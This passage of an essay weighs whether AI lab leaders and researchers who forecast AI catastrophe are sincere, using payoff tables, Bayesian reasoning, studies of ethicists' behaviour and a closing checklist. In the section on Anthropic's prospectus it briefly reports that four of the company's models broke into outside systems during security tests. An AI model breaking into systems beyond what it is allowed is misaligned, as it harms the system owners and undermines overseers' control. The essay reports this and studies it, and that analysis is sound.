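Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Coxon says colleagues stay because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about what one person's departure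 would achieve.

### Why Dario Amodei keeps building

Company leaders are a harder case because they help create the danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. When Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concludes that the two never disagreed about the facts. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) quotes Amodei as expecting AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year.

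Amodei treats the risk as something people can change rather than a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of cosmic dice. He had already called the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

The risk can be small under good choices and still be large overall. If Amodei put the danger at 2% with the right choices and 40% without them, an overall estimate of 10% would imply a 79% chance of the right choices being made, and an estimate of 25% would imply about 39%. He hasn't published such a breakdown, and a critic could learn more from it than from the range.

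Amodei has reasons for building AI besides the familiar one that somebody else would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that holding back would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. He also thinks a careful company can improve its rivals' safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. He argues that Anthropic thereby makes AI less dangerous than it would be if the company didn't exist. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

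*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) records that the leaders of two competitors endorsed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to admit independent evaluators, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." President Trump then called the premise a "sick conspiracy". By September 17, three days later, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position. Three days is a short time, but agreement is weak evidence of belief until the person has to give something up for it.

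### When building fits a high estimate

A leader who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe has to compare the risk if the company keeps building AI with the risk if it stops. The table shows this comparison for a leader who puts the risk at 20% if the company keeps building. The last column multiplies the difference between the two risks by the eight billion people now alive.

| What the leader believes about rivals | Risk if the company builds | Risk if it stops | Expected effect of building |
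|---|---|---|---|
| They would build anyway, less carefully | 20% | 25% | 400 million lives saved |
| They would build anyway, just as carefully | 20% | 20% | None |
| They hurry because this company is ahead | 20% | 15% | 400 million lives lost |
| They would join a general halt if it stopped | 20% | 5% | 1.2 billion lives lost |

The leader's overall estimate of the risk doesn't determine whether building would save lives. If the first row had 80% and 85%, building would save just as many. So critics are wrong to argue that nobody could believe in a 20% risk and run an AI company. They would have to dispute the leader's belief about rivals instead.

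There are reasons to doubt that belief. Amodei admits that a leading company influences its competitors more but also speeds up the field, so Anthropic may fit the first and third rows at once. Nobody can measure which effect is larger, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Leaders are also poorly placed to judge, since the first row lets them do good and get rich at the same time. Shapira adds that AI companies end up with leaders who already think it moral to lead one. Most people who put themselves in the third row never apply, so the leaders' agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

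The benefits of AI could justify only a limited amount of extra danger. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, equal to the expected deaths from adding a little under 0.4 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The five extra points in the third row would be justified only if one company's withdrawal delayed AI's benefits by more than 13 years. This calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations would make extinction worse and weaken the case for hurrying.

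### Marketing, self-interest and sincerity

The Atlantic article calls executives' alarm "perversely excellent marketing" for a product powerful enough to be frightening, and a good lobbying line for companies that present themselves as the only ones able to control it. It adds that executives later began calling Chinese AI a greater threat than rogue AI, which is an argument for building faster.

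In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes a different criticism, that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. But Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine. Evidence of self-interest is not evidence of lying, because someone can sincerely expect a 20% risk and still build AI mainly for money or power, particularly if they think rivals would build it anyway. The next table shows how three kinds of leader would probably behave.

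| Evidence | Exaggerates the danger for gain | Believes in it, builds for gain | Believes in it, builds to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried before having a company to promote | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Gives the same warnings in private | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Gives up profit for safety when no one is watching | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Supports rules that would cost the company its lead | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely, if rivals are as careful |

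The first two rows are evidence that Amodei is sincere. He was working on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and Coxon's account suggests that its staff talk about the danger among themselves much as they do in public. The evidence for the third row is weaker. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but an outsider would need the company's internal forecasts to know how much it gave up each time.

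His proposals fall short of what the fourth row describes. In September he argued that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leader who cared only about money might support that too, since it would keep the companies in their current order. In November he went further and promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

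In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks Anthropic's promise amounts to slowing down to 85. If AI reaches a critical level after six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, the promised waiting periods add up to only 12 weeks. Amodei calls the measure a first small step. Anthropic accepted a real sacrifice alone, but the promise is weak evidence of sincerity because a less worried company could make the same sacrifice.

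A leader's refusal to slow down much further alone doesn't prove bad faith, because a leader in the first row of the payoff table would also refuse. Better evidence would be private messages in which leaders discuss the danger with no audience in mind, or a decision to hold back a profitable model before anyone outside knew of a problem. It would also help if Anthropic said in advance which findings would make it stop. Without that, nobody can tell whether its promise to stop constrains it, especially when its head of alignment science says there is no plan for superintelligence.

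### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had a reason to choose its words carefully in the prospectus for its share sale, made public on October 26, 2026. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the organization shared this concern. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

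In September, before the filing, The State of AI argued that talking about existential risk carried unusually little downside for Anthropic, because such warnings distinguished it from rivals. Managers are legally liable for statements in a prospectus. This makes some statements riskier to make, but not the one that matters most here, the warning about existential risk. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over offering documents that misstate or omit an important fact. They usually sue after the share price falls, complaining that the company hid a danger, and hardly ever because it warned too much.

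Liability therefore gave Anthropic a strong reason to mention catastrophe, even if its managers thought the chance was one in a thousand, and no reason to give a figure. After Amodei's public estimate of 10% to 25% and Hubinger's post, omitting the subject would have clearly exposed the company to a lawsuit, so the prospectus doesn't independently confirm what they had said. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for extinction, the gravest risk, because no investors or courts would remain afterward.

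Liability makes a statement more credible when company records could prove it false. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that four of its models broke into outside systems during security tests, and that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks. Emails could also confirm or refute its admission that people inside the organization worry about catastrophe. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that some people there worry, but the prospectus doesn't show whether they would put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 25%.

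Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger of AI. He finds only brief mentions of existential risk, all in the passive voice, and an effort to sound like a normal business. If this is right, it counts against the theory that Anthropic talks about doom to raise its share price, because the company talked about it less when it was selling shares. But it could also mean that Anthropic adjusts its message to its audience. As Mowshowitz reads the business plan, Anthropic is relying on AI that improves AI and expects to lose to its rivals without it. In September Amodei had told the public that companies must pursue this "very carefully, if at all".

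Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to anyone else, and wants a second document for the public. We can infer little from this omission about what Anthropic's managers believe, because risk factors exist to describe threats to investors' money. For example, in one passage the company describes the danger of models developing faster than its safety measures in terms of regulation, reputation and harm to the business.

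Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that investors bought $81.3 billion of shares despite the warnings, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. These investors could have believed the warnings and still bought, since fear of extinction gives them little reason to avoid shares.

### Whose lives get reported

Reporters look for people whose behavior makes a good story, so the published cases are a poor guide to how common that behavior is. Suppose 10% of AI researchers pay nothing into a pension, whatever they think about extinction. A journalist who calls 20 worried researchers can expect to find two who don't save, and readers will conclude that fear of AI is the reason. Critics select for the opposite behavior when they repeat the story of Bloom's professor, who apparently hadn't let his 99% estimate affect his finances.

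People rarely ask forecasters with low estimates how they live. If someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has no pension or keeps a year's food in the basement, few people write about the contradiction. Critics need these forecasters as a comparison group for those with high estimates.

Resignations have the same problem. According to paddo, Coxon's announcement drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's did when he left OpenAI. People who leave quietly, or who turn down an AI company's offer because they think the work is dangerous, may give up more money than Coxon did without appearing in any record. Small stories also become more striking as people pass them on. The forum account of the workplace where staff paid only the minimum into their pensions was titled as if nobody there paid in at all.

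## How much an inconsistency says about sincerity

Suppose a critic finds that an expert who warns of AI catastrophe saves, spends and plans like everyone else in the office. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows that the critic may have learned almost nothing or a great deal about the expert's honesty. How much depends mostly on how often *sincere* experts with the same estimate would live that way.

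### Counting experts

Imagine 1,000 experts who all give the same estimate. Before looking at how they live, the critic thinks 20% of them are insincere, meaning they don't believe it. That makes 200 insincere experts and 800 sincere ones. Insincere experts have little reason to change their lives, so suppose 95% of them, or 190, live like their neighbors.

If 80% of the 800 sincere experts also live unchanged, they add 640 people to the 190 insincere experts who do. The chance that an unchanged expert is insincere is then 190/830, or about 23%, only three points higher than before the critic learned how the expert lives. If only 20% of the sincere experts live unchanged, they number 160, and the chance is 190/350, or about 54%.

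The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of insincere who live unchanged / share of sincere who live unchanged)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. It is 95/80, or about 1.2, in the first case and 95/20, or 4.75, in the second.

| Sincere experts who would live unchanged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of insincerity afterwards |
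|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 54% |
| 5% | 19 | 83% |

The 95% for insincere experts matters much less, because any reasonable guess will be high, and raising it to 100% would only move the 54% to 56%. The result does depend heavily on the critic's starting figure. With a likelihood ratio of 4.75, a critic who starts at 5% ends at 20%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 83%. Two critics can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from a pension is and still disagree about whether the expert is sincere.

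Critics often cite several ordinary choices at once, such as an expert's pension, mortgage and college fund. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.75, would raise the probability that the expert is insincere from 20% to 96%. But if the expert's husband manages the family's money, that may explain all three choices, and together they would count for little more than one.

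### Anna and Martin

Two hypothetical experts, Anna and Martin, have changed nothing about how they live. Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while Martin thinks there is a 90% chance that it will do so within five years.

Anna's estimate, spread evenly over time, is a risk of about 0.14% a year. In the saving model, that risk justifies about $700 of extra spending a year if she has $1 million. Perhaps 94% of sincere people with her estimate would show no visible change, so seeing none in Anna raises the chance that she is insincere only from 20% to 20.2%.

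By the same model, Martin should spend 26% of his wealth in the first year, or 8.4% if he expects the danger to end after five years. Some people who sincerely hold such a belief would still fail to act on it, for reasons psychologists have found in other settings. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (2025) argues that earlier theories did not explain when a particular belief influences behavior. Its own account includes "belief-to-behavior inferences", the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action. Martin may never have reasoned from his belief to a decision about his pension.

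How much we can infer about an expert's sincerity from his conduct also depends on what he did. Nobody has measured the shares in this table, so I have used guesses to show the method.

| What Martin does | Insincere experts who would do it | Sincere experts who would do it | Chance that he is insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a baby | 10% | 9% | 22% |
| Leaves an automatic pension payment running | 95% | 70% | 25% |
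| Decides every month to save as much as his colleagues, for two years | 95% | 20% | 54% |
| Starts paying extra into an account he can't touch for 20 years | 10% | 1% | 71% |

Few experts, sincere or insincere, would open the locked account, but an insincere expert is ten times as likely to do it. The strength of the evidence depends on that ratio, not on how rare the behavior is. Having a baby is almost no evidence of insincerity, because people who expect disaster disagree about whether it is a reason to have children.

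If Martin says he means a takeover that leaves people alive but poor, saving is sensible, and the 20% in the third row might become 80%. The chance of insincerity would then be 23%, the same as for someone far less alarmed. A critic may also suspect Martin more than Anna from the start because a 90% forecast attracts more attention. That is a fair reason for a higher starting figure, but the critic should choose it before looking at his savings to avoid counting the same suspicion twice.

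### When the expert makes a sacrifice

Suppose Martin instead empties his pension and leaves a well-paid job to campaign. If 80% of sincere experts with his estimate would make a change like this and only 5% of insincere ones would, the chance that he is insincere falls from 20% to 1.5%.

The 5% may be too low, because people also make sacrifices to show loyalty to a group. In four studies by Lang et al. (2023), 1,440 Americans played a game in which groups competed for resources. Costly signals brought the more cooperative players together, and their groups would have won most of the contests. The signals didn't have the same effect when the experimenters assigned people to send them. Choosing to send a costly signal was therefore a good sign that a player would help the group. It would be just as good a sign of that in a movement whose members were loyal to each other but unsure of its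 forecasts.

If Martin's friends admire people who give up their pensions, perhaps 40% of insincere experts in his position would give up theirs too. The chance that he is insincere would then fall only to 11%. *Evolution of Costly Displays* describes acts that look like sacrifices to anyone who doesn't hold the matching belief, and models how such acts and beliefs can sustain each other in a group. An observer who counts only the money will miss the friends and status that Martin gains.

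Public zeal can mislead observers in a similar way. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan describe researchers' argument that audiences see people who enforce a norm as more sincere in following it, although the enforcers are more likely to have broken it in private. A forecaster who scolds colleagues for complacency may look more convinced than one who quietly moves money out of a pension, but moving the money is better evidence of belief.

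A person can also sincerely believe something they say out of loyalty. Funkhouser argues in *The Signaling Mind* that some genuine beliefs work mainly as signals to other people or to oneself. So even proof that Martin gave up his job partly to impress his friends would not show that he doubts his 90% estimate.

### People who half believe

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that many people fall somewhere between believing what they say and not believing it. The calculation so far has left out this possibility by sorting experts into those who believe their number and those who don't. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Kaipeng accepts the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad and sincerely says so, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. In another, Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed,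 then drives toward it two mornings in a row.

Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of tendencies to say certain things, draw certain conclusions, and act and feel in certain ways. Kaipeng has only some of the tendencies that go with believing that death is harmless. Schwitzgebel would therefore describe how Kaipeng reacts in different situations rather than say simply that he does or doesn't believe it. Such mixed cases are one reason Schwitzgebel gives for doubting that a single number can always express how strongly someone believes something.

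Some sincere experts with Martin's estimate are probably like Kaipeng. Suppose 150 of the 800 in the example are, and that 135 of those 150 live unchanged, along with 25 of the other 650. The total living unchanged is still 160, or 20% of the 800. The table shows how the proportions change once we learn that Martin lives unchanged.

| Martin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't believe his estimate | 20% | 54% |
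| Sincerely asserts it, but it hasn't reached his habits | 15% | 39% |
| Believes it in every respect | 65% | 7% |

Given the inconsistency, it is very likely that the expert doesn't fully believe his estimate, but only slightly more likely than not that he is lying.

Other philosophers prefer a definite answer about what such people believe. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman go by the person's considered judgment, and Gendler calls the automatic reaction an "alief". David Hunter goes by the pattern of behavior. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the view that confidence can change sharply with the situation, so Martin could be 90% sure on a conference stage and much less sure when he fills in a pension form. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to say what a person thinks in general, for example while mowing the lawn.

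Martin's considered judgment matters most to someone who wants to learn about AI from him, because it is most likely to reflect what he knows about the subject, while his habits matter more to someone deciding whether to lend him money.

A man who believes the ice is thin will normally warn other skaters, but his silence isn't evidence against that belief if he hasn't seen them. Schwitzgebel argues that there must be some limit to such excuses, or we could defend any claim about what a person believes. Someone defending Martin's sincerity might explain his pension by inertia, his new mortgage by his family and his ten-year training course by love of the subject. Each excuse may be true, but if the defender would accept one for anything Martin did, calling him a believer no longer helps us predict what he will do.

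### What ethics professors eat

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust collected data that we can use to calculate a real likelihood ratio. They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments in five American states for *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011). Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with only 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, and that difference could be due to chance.

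Among ethicists who called eating meat bad, 27% had eaten meat at that meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. The likelihood ratio is 52/27, or about 1.9. An observer who knows nothing about an ethicist's views should start with a 40% chance that the ethicist doesn't think eating meat is bad, and seeing the ethicist eat a steak at dinner should raise that to about 56%. An observer who concluded from the steak that the ethicist saw nothing wrong with eating meat would therefore be wrong about 44% of the time.

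People with the strongest views were more consistent. Twelve respondents across the three groups called eating meat "very morally bad", and none had eaten it at their last evening meal. If they had been as likely to eat meat as disapproving respondents in general, there would have been about a 2% chance that none of them had eaten it. This supports expecting more consistency from Martin than from Anna, although twelve people is a very small sample.

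On another question, professors' behavior was almost unrelated to their opinions. The researchers sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. Professors who thought it bad not to answer students consistently replied to 63% of the emails, and the rest replied to 61%. Across all the measures, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, estimated a correlation of 0.20 between ethicists' moral attitudes and their behavior, and found no clear difference from other professors. Studying a subject professionally evidently doesn't guarantee that people act on their conclusions.

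The meat figures are self-reported, and professors who disapproved of eating meat had a reason to underreport it. If some did, the true ratio is even closer to 1. People can also excuse acting against a moral opinion in a way that doesn't work for Martin's forecast. In *Cheeseburger ethics*, Schwitzgebel imagines an ethicist who teaches that eating meat is wrong, then orders a cheeseburger at lunch. She explains that she aims only to be about as good as the people around her. Martin can't explain keeping his savings this way, because spending them would be a pleasure, not a sacrifice. An AI researcher who thinks the work is dangerous but keeps doing it because everyone else does could give the ethicist's explanation.

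### Rejecting a claim because the speaker is a hypocrite

Suppose a father who smokes tells his son not to, and the son concludes from his father's habit that smoking is harmless. The son has committed a fallacy that logicians call *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", because his father's habit has no bearing on what tobacco does to lungs. Likewise, Martin's finances don't affect how safe AI is.

Aikin (2008) argues in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* that the son may still have a point. People who accept a claim on someone's authority need that person to be sincere, and hypocrisy can be a reason to doubt that sincerity. But the conduct counts as evidence only if it is regular, close in time to the claim, and in circumstances where the claim applies. A vegetarian who once gives in and eats ribs is weak-willed, not insincere. A parent who sends a child to bed at 7:30 and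 stays up until midnight isn't applying a double standard, since adults need less sleep.

Aikin also describes a train robbery in which the passengers could overpower the robber together, but anyone who tried it alone would be shot. A passenger who says everyone should rush the robber isn't a hypocrite for staying seated. The head of an AI company who calls for a joint slowdown but won't stop alone has the same defense, if the company really would slow down when the others did.

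Doubts about sincerity matter more when a claim rests on someone's word. If an expert publishes an argument, readers can check its steps whatever they think of the expert, although Aikin notes that an insincere speaker may have picked the evidence selectively. A bare number like "10%" gives readers little to check.

Suppose a reader puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% and would raise this to 10% after hearing from an expert who was certainly sincere. Hearing from an insincere expert would leave the estimate at 5%. If there is a 20% chance that the expert is insincere, the reader's estimate should be 9%. If learning that the expert lives an ordinary life raises that chance to 23%, the estimate falls to 8.9%, and if it raises the chance to 54%, the estimate falls to 7.3%. Proof that the expert lied would only return the estimate to 5%, and would not be evidence that AI is safe unless the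 expert had lied to hide a reason for thinking so.

### Why hypocrites annoy people

Anger at hypocrites can make this kind of reasoning harder. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017), co-written by Paul Bloom, who told the story of the professor at the festival, tested why people feel this anger. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people in the first experiment read about misconduct such as an athlete taking banned drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned it, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. Condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than openly claiming not to commit it.

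In a later experiment, participants thought less of someone who downloaded music illegally and condemned the practice than of someone who did it and denied it. But they thought no less of people who condemned a wrong and admitted that they sometimes committed it than of people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to an unrelated wrong didn't help. Jordan and her co-authors conclude that people dislike hypocrites for creating a false impression of virtue, not for being inconsistent.

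A forecast isn't a moral reproach, so the results may not apply fully to AI experts. They do suggest why Bloom's professor, who avoided the question about his retirement, makes a worse impression than Liron Shapira, who explains openly why he lives much as he would anyway. Shapira's candor is a fair reason to like him more, but it doesn't show that his estimate is better founded or that the professor lied about his. A critic who thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna is insincere will still think so after seeing her pension, but may believe that the pension proved her insincere.

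*On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies with 3,545 participants and finds that people who admit to a flexible view, such as "It is sometimes okay to lie", can be penalized more than hypocrites are. An expert whose honest answer is "somewhere between 5% and 40%, and I haven't worked out what that means for my savings" may therefore have a reason to give a simpler one.

### A checklist for a real case

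1. Pin down the estimate. Ask the expert: "What exactly would have happened, by when, and would your own money still be of any use to you?"
2. Ask what comes next: "If we get past that date, do you expect the danger to be over?"
3. Before looking at the expert's conduct, guess how many sincere people with this estimate would behave that way, and how many insincere ones. If the two guesses are close, the conduct can't settle anything, so look for a different choice.
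4. Prefer recent, repeated decisions to old commitments and automatic payments, and find out what colleagues with low estimates do.
5. Ask: "What would you do differently if you thought the risk was one in a thousand?" An expert who can name something has at least connected the number to their life. If the answer is "nothing", ask why, and consider whether the same reason would excuse any behavior at all.
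6. If the expert has made a sacrifice, find out who knew about it and what the expert gained from their approval.
7. Decide separately whether the expert is lying, has a belief that hasn't reached their habits, or has acted consistently all along.
8. Change your own estimate of the danger only as far as it depended on this person's word.
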